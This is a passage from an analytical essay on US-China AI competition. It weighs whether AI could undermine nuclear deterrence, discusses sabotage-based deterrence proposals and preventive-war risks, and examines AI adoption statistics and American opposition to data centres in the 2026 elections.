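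The mathematical point is weaker than it sounds because many NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions, and typical cases can be easy. It is stronger here than usual because an attacker needs near-certainty and the defender can make the cases difficult. A better argument is that an AI, however intelligent, cannot extract information the sensors never collected.

### Intercepting what survives

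A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Intercepting a decoy usually costs the defender much more than the decoy cost the attacker.

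Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. AI then does most of the design, testing and paperwork, which cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same. A country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

But the example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would make the two prices equal. His figures for two American rocket companies suggest that even a tenfold fall would be difficult. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of today's, a two- to threefold reduction. Pimpale expects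 further savings in production because engineering also accounts for much of the price of parts. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its materials cost a few thousand.

The more serious problem is his assumption that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival six or seven months behind in AI would get similar savings six or seven months later, and could spend them on missiles and decoys. The argument therefore holds only if the leader is years ahead, or if rivals copy it so little that its factories pull ahead too. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy's port.

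### Cyber operations and broken codes

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Even malware that only delayed a response could give the attacker time to hit launchers and submarines.

Nuclear command systems are large and deliberately redundant. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. Even cutting the links between leaders and their weapons may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An intruder would also need to stay in the networks undetected for a long time, since a rival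 that found malware there might conclude that an attack had begun.

AI should help defenders too. The RAND study predicts that it will reduce the number of flaws in new software, though an enemy that took over a defender's AI could gain access to everything it protects. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will benefit first and defenders in the long run. The order matters for nuclear deterrence, which could fail if attackers had the advantage for even a year.

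Cryptography protects the messages in these systems, and in 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in it. Pruet and colleagues had warned in February that an enemy who broke it could fake messages, which might lead one side to misread the other and escalate.

A government that finds such a weakness has to decide whether to disclose it. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can exploit it, but its own systems may remain exposed to a rival that finds the same flaw. If it publishes, everyone can make repairs, though attackers may act before the repairs are finished. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers described it openly. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten how long such secrets last, because a rival could rediscover them inside a data centre without stealing anything. A government that expected this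 would have less reason to keep a flaw secret, and more reason to use it quickly if it did.

### New weapons and large numbers of drones

A leader might be unwilling to kill tens of millions of people even if a first strike were technically feasible. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could also weaken this restraint. A warhead that lands within a few metres of a silo can be much smaller, and he estimates that an attack with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could also cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the victim little time to launch its own. These weapons would help against silos, whose locations are known, but not against submarines the attacker had not found.

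Cheap drones could change conventional war more than they change deterrence. The RAND study uses Lanchester's square law, an old model of combat in which a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. Under this law, 300 robotic jets that are each nine times as effective as a simple drone have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a suitable robotic aircraft, so 950 of the robotic aircraft would cost as much as about 200 J-20s.

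The model assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at every other, which is seldom true in real battles. If the model is roughly right, the advantage goes to whoever can build the largest number of adequate machines, and China has the larger industrial base. Aschenbrenner's billions of drones could defeat an army, but they would remove a nuclear deterrent only if they could also reach every missile silo, missile truck and submarine before anyone gave an order to fire.

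### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much, and it probably reassured Western European governments facing a much larger Soviet army.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, which American and British aircraft then supplied for almost a year. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were building a bomb with help from spies in the Manhattan Project, and they finished it several years before American intelligence expected.

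American leaders never used their nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its first bomb. Winter-Levy says they did not want to start another war and did not believe the public would tolerate a surprise attack. They also had few weapons. Declassified American figures put the stockpile at 9 bombs in 1946 and 170 in 1949, and slow bombers would have had to carry them.

Someone who expects AI to be decisive can fairly reply that the American nuclear monopoly was too weak to be a good test. Far better AI might find a secret laboratory and quietly delay its work, which an atomic bomb could not do, and a president who would never order a nuclear attack might well approve a computer virus. But the comparison also understates the risk to the leading country. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948, whereas China has hundreds of missiles, so using an AI lead against China would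 carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that President Truman did not face.

### Sabotage as a way to deter the leader

The country that is behind could also try to stop the leader's AI project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects this and proposes turning it into a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which endangers its rivals, or lose control, which endangers everybody. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and the threat of sabotage might persuade the leader not to begin.

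Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They recommend that governments tell each other what would provoke them, respond in steps, and allow inspections.

RAND researchers have made the most thorough criticisms of the proposal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates several that he published with two colleagues. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so is hard to believe, and that there is no obvious moment to carry it out. Two governments watching each other for ambiguous signs could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also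 thinks the proposal reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

RAND also objects that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If success is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and being sabotaged is worth −10 because of wasted effort, then racing has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, where p is the probability that sabotage works. Racing is then better than stopping until p reaches about 91 percent. If further penalties lowered the value of being sabotaged to −100, a 50 percent chance would be enough to remove the advantage of racing. The threat of sabotage therefore needs either extremely reliable sabotage or a punishment that goes beyond the AI project, and such a punishment brings the two countries closer to war.

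Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even imperfect threats would make a racing state spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. They say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also point out that large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They say vague warnings can work, since American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

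The reply about races in general is fair, but a rival that can see a data centre still can't tell what is running inside it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises this problem. Anthropic has kept finished models to itself for months, and its staff are gradually handing research over to AI. A rival might not be able to identify a specific day when recursive self-improvement began.

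Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect data centres by dispersing them and strengthening their defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly recommends that the United States build up its ability to withstand AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This is sound advice if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, but a promise of restraint would do much less to reassure a country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within months.

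### Preventive war and the Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. To be decisive, the advantage would have to include a way around nuclear deterrence. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories rather than wait, even at some risk of nuclear war.

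Better secrecy would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the technology, China could keep up and the American project would gain little. If they could not, China would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the leader avoids this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know how far along the project is, or believe they can still win. In the last case the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety work.

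They conclude that the choice is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is greater than one in nine.

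This much patience depends on the lone racer gaining little. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 9, q has to exceed one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who gave racing alone and mutual restraint the same payoff, were already less optimistic. Katzke and Futerman justify the low payoff by citing the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a small group seizing power at home. Someone who thinks those risks are small will see a prisoner's dilemma instead.

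There is little evidence that a trailing state would attack. In one war game, runners-up regularly did so, but the players were not risking real cities. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see no approaching moment of strategic defeat, which is reassuring for now but also means that nobody has observed how Beijing would behave if it saw one.

The paper's argument is strongest against promises of sudden, total victory. It applies less to the case for a modest, durable lead, since a gradual advantage would let rivals keep their deterrents. LawAI argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger whoever wins.

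### What would show that deterrence is failing

The leader would need to build most of what Pimpale describes before using it, and rivals could count the radar satellites, underwater drones and orbiting interceptors as they appeared. A few dozen interceptors would mean little, but tens of thousands that were cheaper than the missiles and decoys they were meant to stop would be a serious warning, especially if the other side was no longer adding weapons as fast.

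The defender might change its behaviour earlier. A government that doubted its second strike could disperse its launchers, give junior commanders authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. All of these steps make accidents more likely. They would show that the government was afraid, but not that its weapons were vulnerable. RAND workshops in 2017 concluded that even modest improvements in tracking missiles could undermine a state's sense of security, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). China's recent nuclear build-up is also ambiguous evidence, because it began before AI could do any of this.

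The best direct evidence would be a navy's ability to track all of its own quietest submarines for weeks while their crews used decoys and tried to escape. The navy would almost certainly keep that result secret. Better analysis of data that a country already collects would be even harder to notice, because it requires no new satellites or ships. Winter-Levy thinks such analysis could start a dangerous period without the other side knowing, and the danger would last as long as AI improved faster than the defender changed how it hid its weapons.

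## Who puts AI to wider use, and how much that counts

If nuclear weapons prevent either country from using AI to dominate the other, economic growth will matter more, because military strength depends on it in the long run. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that uses a new technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country invented it.

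### How a technology shifts power

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. These keep improving for a long time, most industries can use them, and they depend on other inventions to be of much use, so they take decades to change an economy. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) gives the example of factories, which became much more productive only after their owners rebuilt the whole power system to give each machine its own electric motor. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, Ding says that electrification raised American productivity four decades after the first dynamo.

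The delay gives other countries time to overtake the inventor. Ding thinks that to do this they need many people with ordinary engineering skills, and institutions that keep training them. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers the main cases. Britain gained most from the first Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers, some of them taught at night lectures, who took machinery from one industry to another. In the late 19th century Germany was famous for its chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading the use of machine tools. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, while American businesses made wider use of computers.

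Ding applied the theory to AI policy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He argues that American security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI that they expect to end within a few years, when they should be preparing for a marathon. Most of the paper sets out a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy. He had told a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that widening the pool of AI workers, for example through community colleges, might matter at least as much as training the best experts.

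Ding's reviewers mostly find the history persuasive, but they doubt how useful it is for predicting the future. Daniel Drezner objects that analysts using the theory can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can make an early estimate from the range of patents that mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the harder problem that Ding does not specify which kinds of training work, so an analyst could credit whatever kind the winning country had. Mazarr's seven characteristics have the same weakness.

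David Kang offers another explanation, that Japan failed because it had far fewer people than the United States. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 percent for China's now. Japan was therefore a serious challenger, but the comparison does not show that computers, rather than population, decided the outcome.

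Ding also told the senators that his evidence was about economic growth and had less bearing on military power. Someone could therefore accept all of his historical evidence and still expect superintelligence to defeat a nuclear deterrent within a few years.

### Which country uses AI more

People who accept Ding's theory disagree about who is ahead. His book concludes that the United States is better placed to train the people AI requires. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites the same book and concludes that China may be years ahead.

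Ding's case for the United States rests partly on international rankings. In his 2023 testimony, he put China's average world rank at 13.8 on measures of invention, close to America's 11.9. On measures of how well a country spreads new technology, China's average rank was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. Some of his other evidence is now outdated, such as his reports that Chinese businesses were slow to install industrial robots and that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by years rather than months.

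Klaassen and McDonald point to China's 18 fully automated port terminals and to 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek. These projects are impressive, but China has tens of thousands of hospitals, and Qian warns against treating examples as representative.

Which country leads in AI use depends on the measure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a November 2025 Microsoft estimate that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. Because China has a larger population, that still meant about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a survey in which 83 percent of organisations in China regularly used generative AI, compared with 65 percent in the United States. The United States leads by 24 percent to 19 in full implementation, meaning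 that a company has automated and redesigned whole processes.

The 83 percent is hard to believe as a figure for Chinese business in general. Elsewhere in the same paper, Qian and Liu use a 2023 estimate from China Daily that only 15 percent of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI. Two years of growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a survey that reached mostly large companies with technology budgets would explain it.

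Microsoft's figures are more relevant to Ding's question, because productivity depends on what share of a country's workers use AI well. The United States is ahead on Microsoft's measure, but it counts people who use AI for anything, including homework and recipes.

### What counts as using AI

American statistics are much better than Chinese ones, and they still range from 18 to 86 percent.

| Who answered | When | Share using AI |
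|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers, asked about generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Senior executives, asked about any AI technology | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
| Small businesses from a Goldman Sachs training programme | August 2026 | 86% |

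The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey. They differ because large firms use AI more, and weighting by employees counts those firms more heavily. The workers' figure, up from 33 percent in August 2024, comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Workers can use a chatbot without their employer knowing, so surveys of workers should show higher use than surveys of firms. The executives' figure comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) survey described in a Japanese news report, @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026).

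The figure in the last row comes from a Goldman Sachs survey that covered only alumni of the bank's own programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). They are presumably keener on new tools than most small-business owners, so their adoption rate is probably higher. Even among these alumni, only 15 percent had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

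Survey estimates of AI use also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which would include a lawyer's emails or a bakery's advertising. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employee-weighted share at 11 percent under the old question. Within about two months, the figure under the new question was 32 percent. Businesses can't have changed that fast, so most of the rise must come from the wording.

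Mint also cited surveys in which AI use at work stalled or fell during 2025. That slowdown may have been brief, since Allen (2026) found in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that use among workers grew fastest in the last quarter measured, which ended in November.

The best-known Chinese figures are also hard to compare with American ones because they are targets. In August 2025, China's State Council published guidelines for its AI+ ("AI Plus") Initiative, which call for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines do not specify whether this means 70 percent of firms, people or devices, so officials could meet the target in several ways. China's 70 percent is a target for devices and software, while the American 18 percent is a measured share of businesses. Targets affect what local officials fund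 and may well speed up adoption, but Qian lists treating ambitions as achievements among the most common mistakes Americans make about Chinese AI.

### Robots, revenue and armed forces

Robots are China's clearest advantage. Qian and Liu report that China installs about 52 percent of the world's new industrial robots each year. Klaassen and McDonald add that China has passed Germany and Japan in robots per worker, so the total is not only due to the size of its workforce. But many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and use little or no AI. They are better evidence of Chinese factories' skill at automation than of their use of AI, though that skill should help once AI can control machines reliably.

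American companies earn more than Chinese ones from selling AI models. In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and Anthropic $0.9 billion, while Chinese developers remained smaller, according to Qian and Liu. Mint put the big technology companies' AI revenue at about $50 billion a year by the end of 2025, and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that they would eventually need about $650 billion a year to justify their infrastructure spending. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* reports that China's core AI industry was expected to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan (roughly $170 billion) in 2025. That total covers more than 6,000 companies and clearly includes much more than access to models, so it can't be compared directly with Mint's $50 billion figure.

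Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use. A country where good models are almost free could use them everywhere and still have unprofitable AI companies.

Military adoption is harder to measure, because neither country publishes anything like the Census survey for its armed forces. Ding told the Senate committee that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still take a long time to adopt it throughout its branches. A new targeting system in one headquarters is therefore little evidence of what the rest of an army uses. Kahl and Mitre compare how easily each military could adopt AI, rather than what its soldiers use now.

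### Chinese models abroad

Chinese companies have persuaded many developers to use their models. The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, an American service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. It measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Chinese models averaged 11 percent of that traffic in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Akimitsu reports that by July 2026, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent and American models 33 percent.

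Chinese models have kept the lead since. In the week ending 22 November, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and those six alone handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. A company that has settled on one American model usually buys it directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a cloud provider, so that traffic doesn't pass through OpenRouter. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* notes that OpenAI never ranked first on the service in twelve months, probably because its customers go to it directly. People who compare prices and switch often are more likely to use OpenRouter, and they are also the most likely to choose a cheap Chinese model.

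Chinese models' lower prices also make their share of tokens much larger than their share of spending. The Decoder reports that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than American ones. If that held for all of OpenRouter's traffic in July, Chinese models would have received 17 to 44 percent of the money spent on the two countries' models, despite handling twice as many tokens as American models. Some price gaps are far wider. Sinolytics, a German consultancy, found that a million output tokens cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 from Claude Opus 4.8.

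Well-known customers may also use Chinese models less than headlines suggest. Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*, lists Airbnb as an adopter but quotes the company calling its use "limited". Some use is hidden, though. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* found that researchers at American companies often cite Chinese models in their papers, while American patents almost never mention them, perhaps because lawyers prefer to leave them out.

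If winning means the world runs on American technology, as David Sacks argued, these numbers should worry Washington. But open-weight models give China less leverage than market share usually gives a supplier, because a Chinese developer cannot take back a downloaded model the way an American company can cut off a foreign customer. China gains more if foreign programmers build their products around Chinese models and then keep choosing Chinese updates, chips and cloud services.

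### AI that deploys itself

Electricity spread slowly because people had to learn how to use it, invent machines for it and rebuild their factories. The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that sufficiently capable AI might do much of this work itself, which a dynamo could not. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own spread by replacing workers, but Ding's reply does not address this.

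Today, a small manufacturer with no software engineers has to hire some or do without. An AI agent as good as an experienced engineer could study the company's records, write the software it needs, connect it to the old systems and teach the staff to use it. The company could then rent the skills that Ding thinks a country has to build up over decades. Qian and Liu simulated something similar and found that total output grows far faster when AI produces things independently than when people do all the work. But they assumed that AI would work independently, so the simulation can't show how soon companies would allow it.

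Some delays would remain even if AI did all the planning. A factory would still have to order machines and stop production while someone installs them. A hospital would have to decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake, and employees or the public may refuse to cooperate. AI would therefore probably deploy itself first in work that people do entirely on computers.

If the objection is right, American chips would matter more than Ding's theory implies, though not equally in every industry. In offices, the main limit would be the number of chips available to run AI agents, which favours the United States. In factories, it would be how fast a country can build and install machines, where China is stronger.

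People still do most of the work of deploying AI. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey published in 2026 by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos. Of the workers who used AI, 64 percent used it mainly for tasks such as drafting and summarising, and only 6 percent used it to automate work with minimal human involvement. The Census data show that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

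The effect on output has been small too. Klement's *High hopes* reports that the 6,000 executives in the NBER survey, from the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, thought AI had raised their firms' productivity by about 0.3 percent in three years. According to @IT, 89 percent of the firms had noticed no effect.

All of this fits Ding's theory. It is weaker evidence against the objection, because most of the tools in these surveys needed a person to direct them, and the NBER survey ended in January 2026. A technology that could eventually install itself might seem to spread slowly until shortly before it was good enough to do so.

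### Adoption and productivity figures that would decide

One test is whether AI spreads faster than a normal technology would. A new technology often spreads along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of adoption (the number of firms that use it divided by the number that don't) grow at a steady rate. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and firms' plans implied that 22 percent would six months later. That would multiply the odds by about 1.29 in half a year. The table continues the curve at that rate.

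| January of | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 18% |
| 2027 | 27% |
| 2028 | 37% |
| 2029 | 50% |
| 2031 | 73% |

If AI begins to deploy itself, the share should rise well above this curve. The early results were slightly below it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May.

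A firm counts as an adopter even if it uses a chatbot for only one small task, so the gap between firms with and without skilled staff would be more revealing than the adoption rate. About 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already use AI. Ding's theory predicts that such firms will stay ahead for a long time because they have the people to make AI useful. If AI can supply the skills itself, small firms with no engineers should catch up within a few years, and the share of users who automate work with little supervision should rise far above 6 percent.

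Productivity is the most important measure and the slowest to arrive. American executives in the NBER survey expect AI to raise it by 2.3 percent over three years, or less than 0.8 percent a year. If gains of that size came first in places with many trained workers, they would support Ding. If productivity instead rose by several percent a year soon after the release of a much better model, even in firms that had done little to prepare, the objection would look right.

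Comparing the countries would also require Chinese and American statisticians to ask firms the same questions and publish output per hour for the same industries. If China's productivity grew faster while its models stayed six or seven months behind, wider use would be the more likely explanation. If American productivity surged in computer-based work even where few employees had AI skills, the cause would probably be better models and more chips.

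## Public acceptance of AI in the United States and China

AI can raise a country's productivity only if workers are willing to use it and residents tolerate data centres nearby. Surveys suggest that Americans are far warier of AI than Chinese people are. But people may not act on the opinions they give pollsters, so the better test is whether public opinion leads either country to build or use less AI.

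### What Americans object to

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked U.S. adults how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, and the overall figure has hardly moved since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. Jobs are a large part of the worry, with 71 percent of adults in the 2026 survey expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

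These worries have not stopped people from using AI. In another report from June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024 and that about a quarter of adults used a chatbot daily, although majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Americans dislike data centres more than they dislike AI. In March 2026, 71 percent opposed building a data centre in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup asked about nuclear power plants in the same way, and only 53 percent opposed having one nearby. Half of the data centres' opponents mentioned their use of resources, mainly water and electricity. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Fewer mentioned objections to AI itself.

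Gallup's 71 percent includes many people without firm views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 49 percent opposition in February and March, about when Gallup did its survey. Much of the difference is probably because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, while nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65 percent of 3,200 adults opposed.

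Opposition to a local data centre in Annenberg's survey had risen to 61 percent by the summer, while views of AI in general stayed the same. People who used AI often were more hopeful about its effect on the country, but 60 percent of them still opposed a local data centre, compared with 64 percent of people who never used it. Getting more Americans to use AI would therefore probably do little to reduce this opposition. Appeals to the race with China may not work well either, because far more respondents expected AI to hurt the United States in that competition than to help it.

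### Projects blocked or delayed

Local opponents have already stopped many data center projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives second-quarter figures from the same research group. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only cancellations, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) adds further details. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) includes a third count, by a firm called Relae.

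| Period in 2026 | What the figure covers | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| July to September | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion | Random Lengths News |
| July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

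The two estimates for the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. The figure also leaves out some projects stalled by statewide moratoriums in New York and Texas. Relae found that local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects it counted, through formal denials or zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. Developers may have several reasons for withdrawing, so the 11 are clearer evidence that opposition works.

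But these sums don't measure how much investment the country has lost. A company that one county turns away can apply in another, and it may have planned to spend the money over many years. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026.

Opponents can also raise the cost of projects they fail to stop. American banks are looking more closely at local support and permits before they lend, according to Dagens PS's Swedish business report *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Some restrictions now cover whole states. New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Sunnucks, in *Blue blowout*, cites a count of 372 moratoriums and 43 permanent bans across the country.

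### How much data centres mattered in the midterms

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who had taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centres and related facilities.

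Dan Wang points out in The Freedom Frequency that candidates who "harnessed anger against data centers" won statewide races in Texas and Ohio. Nazzaro and Frazin go further in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, writing that the backlash helped Democrats win key races. Hashim (2026) disagrees in the Transformer article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, saying that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

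Data centres seem to have been a common grievance among American voters but almost nobody's main one. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The NBC pollsters asked about data centres by name and let voters call several issues major factors, whereas the Times/Siena pollsters asked people to name one issue in their own words.

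In a survey analysis published in Talking Points Memo, people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is the best statistical evidence that opposition to data centres affects which party people support, but the cause could run the other way. Trump strongly supports data centres, so some voters who had already turned against him may then have turned against data centres.

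Other evidence suggests that the effect was small. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", so voters may not have believed him.

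A minor issue can still decide a close race. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* reports that Jeff Van Drew, a Republican congressman in New Jersey, lost by three points after winning by 17 in 2024. He had supported a large data centre in his district before backing away from it. If slightly more than 1.5 percent of voters switched from Van Drew to his opponent because of the data centre, it decided the race, though most of the 20-point swing would still have had other causes. The winner, Zack Mullock, did best in the county where the data centre is being built, but he isn't sure how much it helped him.

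Hashim's judgement is more convincing for the election as a whole. Wang is right that critics of data centres won in Texas and Ohio, but Democrats also won in Kansas and South Carolina that year, and voters cared most about the economy. The local ballot measures are much better evidence of public opinion on data centres, because those voters were not choosing between parties.

Hashim still expects the election to have a large effect on construction. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium in Texas, which has more data centres than any state except Virginia. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary moratoriums might affect about 45 percent of the planned data-centre capacity in the United States. Politicians' beliefs about the election could matter too. The Democrats' campaign committee had encouraged messages about AI and data centres in almost half of the most competitive House races, and other candidates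 may now copy the winners.

### What Chinese optimism measures

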